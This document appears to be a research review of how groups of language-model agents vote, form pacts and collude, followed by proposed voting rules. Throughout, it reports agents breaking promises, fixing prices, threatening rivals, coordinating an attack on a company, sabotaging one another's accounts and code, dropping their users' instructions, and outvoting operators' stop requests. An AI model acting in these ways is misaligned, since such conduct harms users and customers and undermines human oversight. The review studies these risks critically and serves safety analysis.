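Murphy prints excerpts from one game. Its players had random four-letter labels, and the five who matter most are called P, Q, F, X and Z here, after the first letters of their labels.

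In the first round, X and Z agreed not to vote against each other and to vote together against whoever made the weakest pitch. Q and F also formed a pact, and P and several other players promised not to vote against each other. By the third round, only these five were left. Q told the group that P and X were using almost the same phrases about what to punish, and argued that they were coordinating. P, X and Z all voted against Q, and all three cited its accusations as a reason. Q and F kept their pact but voted for different targets, so three votes were enough to remove Q.

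Q explained its vote by writing that it and P had agreed that round not to vote against each other. If so, P broke the agreement in the same round. P went on to win the game.

X kept its pact with Z until three players remained. X and P then both voted against Z, although X could have joined Z in voting P out. X told the jury that this vote showed it put its rules above its relationships, but it lost the final to P.

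Q relied on a promise that P had a reason to break, so the caution that the theory recommends would have helped it. But one game can't show how often players break such promises, and Murphy gives no count of broken pacts. Counting them would be difficult, because the players often left themselves exceptions. By the third round, the pact between X and Z allowed a vote against a partner who was evasive or caused chaos, and a player could justify almost any vote under such terms. Murphy has released the logs, including private messages and reasons for votes, so other researchers could attempt a count.

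### Votes for a model from the same developer

Murphy also tested whether jurors favour finalists from their own developer, using games where the two finalists came from different developers. Jurors from the same developer as a finalist were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for that finalist than jurors from other developers were (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8), after adjusting for the general popularity of each developer's finalists.

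| Finalist's developer | Extra support from the same developer's jurors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | 10.2 to 21.3 |
| Google | 10.4 points | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | 7.5 points | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | −1.7 to 9.1 |

Only OpenAI's figure is clearly above zero on its own. The jurors couldn't see which model was which, so they probably responded to a familiar style or way of arguing rather than deliberately favoring a model from the same developer.

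This favouritism complicates the ranking, which assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. Eleven of the 49 models came from OpenAI, so OpenAI finalists often had jurors that favoured them. But that can't easily explain GPT-5.5's lead over other OpenAI models, because those models would have benefited too.

### Removing members to reach a shared goal

Players in Agent Island have good reason to distrust each other because only one can win. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) studied removal votes in groups whose members all had the same goal. In their Exclusion game, groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents have to shrink to a target size before time runs out. The target is the starting size of the smallest model family in the group, which is two or three agents for groups of 9 and 12.

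Every round, each agent names another to remove and sends a message to two others. A removal requires two-thirds of the active agents, rounded down, to name the same target, so a group of nine needs six votes and a group of twelve needs eight. Each agent sees the previous round's vote count but only the messages sent to it. The difficulty is agreeing on a target, and it shouldn't matter which agent they choose.

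The agents came from up to five families of open models, including Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. One version of the prompt left out the agents' families. Another gave each agent its own family and everyone else's, with labels such as "agent_0 (Qwen)". In a third version, the researchers shuffled the labels so that every agent received a false one.

| Agents | Success without labels | With true labels | With shuffled labels |
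|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 88.7% | 95% |
| 12 | 82.5% | 50% | 57.5% |
| 25 | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Labels made the groups less successful, and the agents' messages suggest why. One agent, told that it was a Gemma model, proposed removing a GPT agent because this would leave the GPT faction with two members and the others with three. In a group of twelve with four equal families, the target and the other two members of its family can refuse to cooperate. Eight of the other nine agents then have to agree, so one disagreement between the remaining factions can block the removal.

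To measure these factions, Del Giudice and colleagues clustered the agents by which of them adopted votes that others had suggested. They then compared the clusters with the labels on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The match was 0.02 to 0.08 without labels and 0.55 to 0.76 with true labels. With shuffled labels, the clusters matched the false families at 0.55 to 0.69 but the real ones at only 0.03 to 0.29. Replacing family names with colours produced matches as high as 0.95, so the agents weren't simply acting on the reputation of certain models.

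The models were also poor at recognising themselves. They named their own model family correctly 35% of the time when given no label, and repeated a false label 78% of the time when given one.

Del Giudice and colleagues describe the game as having no stakes, because nobody loses by being removed. The prompt is less clear. Its rule is that "You WIN the game" if few enough active agents remain, but it does not specify whether this includes agents already removed. Some agents may have protected their faction because they thought only survivors would win. But agents without labels did better under the same rule, so the labels must at least have given the other agents a way to divide into sides.

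The results seem to conflict with those from Agent Island, where jurors favoured models from their own developer even though the models' identities were hidden. In the Exclusion game, agents without labels showed no such preference. The Agent Island jurors had read long pitches from both finalists, while the Exclusion game agents exchanged short messages and had no prize to award. The two experiments also used different models. Hiding names prevented factions in the Exclusion game, but it may not be enough where agents have more writing to judge.

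### Electing a manager

Members can also vote someone out of a position without expelling them from the group. The same researchers ran a Leader Election game in which a candidate needed three-quarters of the votes. Groups of twelve chose a leader 99% of the time without labels and 86% of the time with them.

Those groups had no leader to replace, but in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), agents vote repeatedly on who should manage them. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The software multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each contributed token returns only 0.32 to the agent that gave it. An agent keeps the most tokens by giving nothing, but all five end up with more if everyone contributes than if no one does. The manager sees each contribution and can take tokens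 from some agents or reward others.

Every five rounds, the group elects a manager. The incumbent defends its record, candidates give speeches and send private offers, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The incumbent can run again and vote for itself. The experiment used six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3, most of which were well behind the leading models by 2026.

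Groups of a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups did so in 4 of 48, and each time the job passed between Claude and Grok. The votes were not unanimous, and several challengers split the opposition. Under this rule, an incumbent wins with two of the five votes, its own and one other, if the remaining three go to different candidates.

The numbers are too small to support Seyedin and colleagues' conclusion that diversity appears to be necessary for leadership change. If mixed groups and groups of copies of one model were equally likely to replace a manager, all four changes would still occur in mixed groups about 16% of the time. Copies of one model also have little reason to vote out a manager when every possible replacement is another copy. Keeping the incumbent didn't seem to reduce their earnings much either, since groups earned about as much with an elected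 manager as with one they could never replace.

A coordinated opposition could have removed an incumbent, but its members would have had to trust one another's promises. Both sides kept their word in only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from the promised vote to the promised reward. Voters broke 39% of these deals and managers broke 33%.

Private offers became more common when the manager received a salary of five tokens a round. The table gives the number of private offers per 100 agent-rounds, where an agent-round is one agent playing one round.

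| Model | Without salary | With salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

A paid job plausibly attracts more bargaining, but not all of these offers were attempts to buy votes. In one of the paper's examples of a deal, Qwen offers to contribute 10 tokens if another agent does the same. The researchers had not checked these categories against human judgement. They ran each condition at most five times and did not report how much the results varied between runs.

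They also found that revealing the models' names did not change how often agents contributed. This may not conflict with the Exclusion game results, because agents in mixed groups with an elected manager already contributed at least 99% of the time, and names could hardly have raised that figure. The names may also have affected votes without lowering contributions.

### A company's claim about a vote to "kill"

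In September 2026, Emergence AI, a New York company that builds AI agents, announced the results of a simulation called Emergence World 2. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that, according to the company, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

*Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), an article from the Hungarian news site Qubit, describes simulated towns of ten agents each. The agents could talk, vote, transfer money, steal and set fires. The software permanently deleted any agent that went 24 hours without credits. The company also staged three attacks: a phishing campaign, a false notice that human lawmakers were planning to shut the town down, and a tool for reading other agents' private notes.

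These conditions gave agents reasons to fear poverty and outsiders, so a vote to remove someone is believable. But Barkley doesn't report which model's town held the vote, what the false information was, how many agents voted for the removal or whether the software carried it out. Without these details, readers can't tell whether the agents were punishing a supposed offender, protecting their credits or playing along with a dramatic story.

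The two news reports also differ on the number of towns. Barkley gives seven, while Qubit gives eight, of which seven used a single model each and one used a mixture. With only one town per model, a difference between towns could reflect either the model or a chance event that affected what followed. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and there appears to be no independent analysis of the vote.

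A paper by the company's researchers, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), describes the first Emergence World and links to its code, but it dates from May, before the later run, so it can't confirm what happened there. Verdict, citing the company, reports that in the first simulation, one agent in a town with mixed models voted to remove both itself and its partner. The theory of self-enforcing coalitions doesn't account for such a vote, because it assumes that every member wants to stay.

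## Coordinated voting among agents and what it means for safety

In the five-pirate game, A keeps 98 coins and gives one each to C and E. The other four could do much better by rejecting the plan together. A would then go overboard, and B could split the 100 coins equally, 25 each. B might well promise to do so.

Once A is gone, though, B needs only two of the four remaining votes. It can keep 99 coins and buy D's vote for one, so breaking the promise earns B an extra 74 coins. C and E would then get nothing, so they do better by accepting the coin A is offering.

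C, D and E could threaten to throw B overboard, with C promising to share the coins equally afterwards. But C could then keep 99 coins by paying E one, which would leave D with nothing. D therefore does better to take B's coin. Each promise of this kind depends on a later one that somebody has a reason to break.

### What would make the promise hold

Suppose B's operator writes the equal split into B's code, so that B can't break its promise. B, C, D and E would then each get 25 coins if A were voted out. A can still survive by offering any two of them 26 coins each and keeping 48. A is certain to lose only if at least three of the four also commit to voting no, whatever A offers.

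B, C and D don't need E if they can make such a commitment. They could agree to reject A's plan and split the coins 34, 33 and 33, leaving E with nothing. Binding promises therefore protect the voters from A, but don't stop three of them from excluding the fourth.

Repeating the game could also keep B honest. Suppose that removal lasts for only one game, that everyone keeps the same place in line, and that another game follows with probability δ. If B ever breaks its promise, the others go back to accepting A's usual plan, which gives B nothing. Keeping the promise earns B 25 coins per game, or $25/(1-\delta)$ on average, while breaking it earns 99 coins once. B should keep its word if

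$$\frac{25}{1-\delta} \geq 99,$$

which requires δ to be at least 75%. A will also try to bribe the voters, but it can offer two of them at most 50 coins each. Refusing that bribe is worthwhile once δ exceeds about 51%.

An enforceable contract can work in a single game. If B has to pay the others a total of 75 coins for proposing anything but an equal split, breaking the promise leaves it with only 24. The pirates could also hand their decisions to a *mediator*, a trusted third party with a published plan. If all four delegate, the mediator rejects A's plan and splits the coins equally. If anyone doesn't, the mediator plays the usual solution on behalf of those who did.

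In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described another possibility, called *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. The four pirates could all submit this one: "If the other three programs are identical to this one, reject A's plan and split the coins equally. Otherwise, play the usual solution." If B changes its copy to try to keep 99 coins, the programs no longer match, so the other three play the usual solution, A's plan passes, and B gets nothing.

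Cooperation that requires identical text is fragile, because a harmless difference in wording would end it. The requirement is also hard to apply to language models. An agent can read another agent's prompt, but an instruction to keep promises doesn't guarantee that the model will keep them.

### Contracts, mediators and reputation in practice

*CoopEval* tested several of these devices with six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models played four games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. In the tests of contracts and mediation, each agent proposed a contract or a mediator's plan, and the agents then voted on which proposal to use.

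The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved. The last column gives results for a simulated population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Device | Mixed population | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with the histories of past partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, with the partner's own history | 32% | – |
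| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these devices can support full cooperation, with a technical qualification for the simpler form of reputation. They can also support universal selfishness, because no agent gains by being the only one to sign a contract or trust a partner. The differences in the table therefore reflect how the models used each device. Reputation did badly partly because agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

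Agents needed only one good proposal, and *CoopEval* reports that in most of the games, at least one won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Agents accepted the winning contract even more often. GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which helps explain why contracts did better in the mixed population.

The gains from contracts were very unequal. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of its payoff under full cooperation, while GPT-4o earned 45%. Contracts can transfer payoffs between players, so a capable agent can use one both to cooperate and to take a larger share.

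These games had two or three players, and cooperation benefited all of them. A voting bloc can use the same devices against a minority, as B, C and D could against E. For example, a contract that stops B from cheating its partners can enforce a cartel as well as a fair deal. *CoopEval* warns that agents may cooperate in ways that harm others.

### Messages and pacts

Agents can try to coordinate by talking, without any enforcement. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a forum post about models from 2025, describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Each agent's only goal was to maximise its profit over eight rounds. Agents could send private messages, but their prompts didn't suggest any use for them.

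The price of each trade was the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's ask. If a buyer bids 90, a seller who asks 60 receives 75, while one who asks 80 receives 85. Sellers therefore gain by raising their asks, as long as no rival undercuts them. With every model tested, agents proposed minimum prices, and some suggested taking turns at the most profitable trades.

OpenAI's o3 read the logs and rated, out of 10, how illegal the conduct looked. The share of games rated 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at 39% and Claude Opus 4 at 36%.

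The messages are good evidence that agents tried to fix prices without being told to. The percentages are less reliable because the post reports no human check on o3's ratings, and o3 was one of the models it rated. When sellers couldn't message each other, some arranged trades with a buyer, and o3 also rated these deals 9 or 10, though a buyer and a seller who agree on a price may simply be bargaining. The prompts also described each agent as an execution algorithm and assigned risk checks to another system, which may have made the models less cautious.

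Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a simpler market. Three to eight sellers had the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Sellers with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Sellers without one matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

Anthropic describes the price matching as collusion too. But competing sellers with equal costs should also charge the same price, so the strength of the evidence for collusion depends on how far above wholesale cost the price settled, which Anthropic doesn't report.

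Voters can form the same kind of cartel. If C, D and E all refuse to sell their votes for less than 20 coins, A's share falls from 98 to 60. But A pays only C and E, so D has no reason to take part unless the group plays again and the others let D have a turn at being paid. The rotation schemes in the auctions solve this problem.

Such agreements often break down, as most of the traceable deals did in Seyedin and colleagues' manager elections. Training also affects how agents behave. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a simulated business contest in which Claude formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training that made the model resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

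Agents have also coordinated outside games. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face.

### Perceived similarity

Two agents that reason alike may cooperate without communicating. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting.

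That argument treats the two choices as independent. Suppose instead that the other player makes the same choice as you with probability $s$, and otherwise defects. Your average payoff is then $2s$ if you cooperate and 1 if you defect, so cooperating is better if $s$ is above 50%. Philosophers who favor *evidential decision theory* accept this reasoning because your choice is evidence about the other player's, while those who favor *causal decision theory* reject it because your choice doesn't affect the other player's.

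Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level. Six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but not at all at 100%, and GPT-4o chose largely at random.

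The models that cooperated mostly did so out of self-interest. Their written reasoning seldom mentioned the other player's welfare, and some of it contained the calculation above. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, the break-even similarity fell from 50% to 20%, and three of the five models they retested switched at lower scores, as the calculation predicts.

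Larger groups are harder to coordinate this way. If each of the others independently has an 80% chance of matching your choice, two others will both match it 64% of the time, and three others will all match it 51% of the time. In a three-player game, only one of the five models, Gemini 3 Flash, still cooperated at high rates when similarity was 60% or higher.

Similarity among the pirates could help them vote together on A's plan, but it would not help once A is voted out and B proposes. The four voters all face the same choice about A's plan, so each might treat its own vote as evidence of how the others will vote. B then faces a choice that no other pirate faces. Its similarity to C gives it no reason to give up 74 coins, unless it also considers games in which C would have been the proposer.

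The models also relied too much on the scores. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised such scores as meaningless, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Somebody could therefore create or strengthen a voting bloc by telling its members that they think alike.

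Kundu and colleagues also measured similarity from the models' answers to real tests. With scores from moral dilemmas or personality questions, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation, close to the result for mediation in *CoopEval*. They achieved less than 2% with scores from very hard exam questions, because their answers to those questions differed more. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might also collude against their users or third parties.

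### Conformity without any agreement

Agents can end up voting together even if none of them is trying to. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave every agent in a group one of two arbitrary opinions at random. They then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked it to choose again. Neither opinion was better, and no agent earned anything by agreeing.

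Let $m$ be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. For nine of the ten models tested, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

$$P(m)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right].$$

The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the *majority force*, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At β = 0, the model chooses at random.

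| Majority force β | Chance of joining a 60% majority | Chance of joining a 75% majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 73% |
| 2 | 69% | 88% |
| 3.75 | 82% | 98% |

A small majority tends to grow only if β is above 1, because otherwise agents join it no more often than its current size would imply. For $N$ agents to agree completely within a reasonable time, β has to exceed about $(\ln N)/2$, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

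For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew, so agreement became very unlikely beyond a certain size. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. The results for the biggest groups come from very few runs, including only one with 1,000 copies of GPT-4 Turbo, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

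*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) explains the limit as a failure of perception. It suggests that agents in large groups miss a narrow majority but recognise a three-to-one majority whatever the group's size. If so, a bloc that already had three-quarters of the votes could attract the rest in a group of any size. De Marzo and colleagues found that the models' performance on simple counting tasks varied little with the length of the list, so an inability to count is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

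The agents in the experiment had nothing to lose by following the majority, so the result doesn't show that they would follow it against their own interests, as in the pirate game, where a pirate who joins the majority could lose coins. The result is more relevant to the many committee votes on questions where a member has no strong view. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that in later work, groups of individually well-behaved agents settled into harmful states purely through conformity, and that reversing the conditions that caused the shift did not simply undo it.

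### Coordination failures and sabotage

Anthropic found that copies of one model often make the same choice even when they can't see each other's choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. Making the same choice can be disastrous when agents compete for a limited resource. Agents that shared a system for running jobs flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million.

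Many agents failed to divide up work when they needed to. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but completed few, apparently because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts largely by each working on their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes.

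Another experiment tested whether a group can combine what its members know by voting. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and voted for one. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but the agents' private facts, when combined, pointed to the right one.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Most groups did badly because discussion reinforced the misleading facts that every agent already had, which can happen even when no agent is selfish.

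The sabotage came from conflicting instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

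Anthropic ran this 120 times for each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the rest or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes only after one agent had locked out the others.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers let the winner take over the program. Their agreement resembles the pirates' promise to share, except that the agents kept theirs without any enforcement. In one contest, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. It was using agenda power, since the choice of measure largely decided the winner.

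The losers also abandoned what their users had asked for. They could have avoided this by asking a human to settle the matter, as agents did in many of the truces. These experiments used only Anthropic's models, mostly in groups of identical copies, so the results may exaggerate how alike agents will be in practice.

### Safety concerns

A bloc with a majority of the votes can outvote everyone else on every question. If five members of a nine-member committee privately agree to vote together, following the majority among themselves, three of them can control the committee. Researchers have observed smaller versions of this, such as the three players who voted Q out in Agent Island and the 15 majority deals that GPT-4.1 passed at one group's expense. The idea that a bloc would last through a long series of votes is an inference, and the coalitions in *NomicLaw* kept changing.

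The people a decision harms may have no vote. For example, agents that agree to raise prices can all benefit while their customers pay more. Researchers have seen agents attempt this in simulated markets, and in Anthropic's contests, agents settled a dispute in a way that went against their users' instructions. No experiment described here measured whether a vote among agents harmed real customers.

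Testing the agents one at a time may not reveal the problem. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) says of agents within one organisation that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can each be *corrigible*, meaning that they accept human correction, while the group is not. This could happen if, for example, five agents decide by majority whether to continue a task, and each votes to stop if its own operator asks. If only one operator asks, the group continues by four votes to one.

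An agent could also control what humans get to choose. If it picks the single plan that people vote on, it can exploit a bad fallback, as Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter does, and the people will appear to have decided freely. This is mostly an inference from theory. The language-model setters in the earlier experiments faced other models and used their position badly. The agent that favoured Rust is closer to this case, but it also dealt only with other agents. Better reasoning would probably increase the risk, since the language-model setters failed mainly because they couldn't predict the votes accurately.

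Finally, votes from similar models may not be independent. Suppose five voters each judge a plan correctly 80% of the time. The majority is right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if the voters are copies that always agree, because the other four votes add no information. A unanimous vote from copies might still look more convincing than a split vote from independent judges.

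Anthropic has observed copies making the same choices. How much this would weaken a particular committee is uncertain, because the choices of agents with different instructions and information will differ more. Anderson argues that shared failures are a reason to monitor a group of agents with a different family of models, since circumstances that mislead the group may also mislead a monitor from the same family.

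### Rules that might help

A higher quorum, such as four votes out of five, stops a bloc of three from passing a plan alone, but it also lets any two members block everything. Good plans also fail more often by accident. If each of five voters approves a good plan 90% of the time, independently, it passes 99% of the time under majority rule, 92% if it needs four votes, and 59% if it needs all five. A higher quorum also doesn't help people without a vote, and copies of one model may easily reach unanimity.

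**A random or hidden order.** In the pirate game, choosing later proposers by lottery raises the price of a vote as much as a binding promise from B would. Suppose A still proposes first, but after each rejection the survivors draw lots for the next turn. Indifferent pirates vote no, as usual.

| Pirates left | Proposer keeps | Proposer pays | Average share before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | Nothing | 50 |
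| 3 | 49 | 51 to one pirate | 33⅓ |
| 4 | 66 | 34 to one pirate | 25 |
| 5 | 48 | 26 each to two pirates | 20 |

A keeps 48 coins instead of 98, and nobody has to trust B. An order fixed in advance but kept secret has the same effect if all orders seem equally likely. The drawbacks are that members can't prepare for their turn, and that anyone who runs the lottery or knows the order gains power over the rest. The rule may also have less effect in practice than in theory. In an experiment by Agranov and colleagues, students divided the prize in much the same way whether or not they knew who would propose next.

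**Keeping a failed proposer.** If A stays in the game after its plan is rejected, five players still share the coins, so an equal split gives each 20 instead of the 25 they would get if A were removed. The others therefore gain less from jointly rejecting the plan, and a dissenter can't lose its vote by making an unpopular proposal. However, a faulty or hostile agent also stays, and proposers risk less by making bad offers. Kim's rule, which takes away only the right to propose, is a compromise, though people in that experiment tended to leave failed proposers out of later deals. Neither rule removes the first proposer's advantage when the order is predictable.

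**Secret ballots** should weaken conformity and vote buying, because agents can't follow a majority they can't see and a buyer can't check that a vote went as promised. They don't stop copies from independently making the same choice, and players in Agent Island formed pacts even though they voted in secret. Secrecy also rules out open, one-at-a-time voting, which prevents agents from all approving a plan they dislike. If humans can't see the votes either, they will find it harder to detect a bloc. The software can avoid this problem by hiding individual votes from the agents while recording them for an auditor.

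Voters that run on different models are less likely to share an error, but weaker models can cancel out the benefit. Three identical voters that are right 80% of the time have a majority that is right 80% of the time. Replacing two of them with independent models that are right 70% of the time raises this to 83%, but if the replacements are right only 65% of the time, it falls to 79%. Models from different developers may not be very independent. On most of the tests that Kundu and colleagues used, their five models scored between 62% and 99% for similarity. Mixing models also creates a basis for factions, as the labelled groups in the Exclusion game showed, so it is safer not to label the models.

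If people choose which plans come to a vote, and in what order, agents can't use agenda power against them. The teachers in the Stanford chamber kept this control. Doing so takes time, and it gives the people in charge the same power over everyone else. Human control can also become a formality. If an agent drafts all the plans and a busy person forwards the best-looking one, the agent is effectively setting the agenda again. People can guard against this by asking for plans from several sources and adding options of their own.

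People can also control the fallback, which takes less work than reviewing every plan. As in the earlier budget example, an agent gains much less from choosing the plan if people can comfortably reject it.
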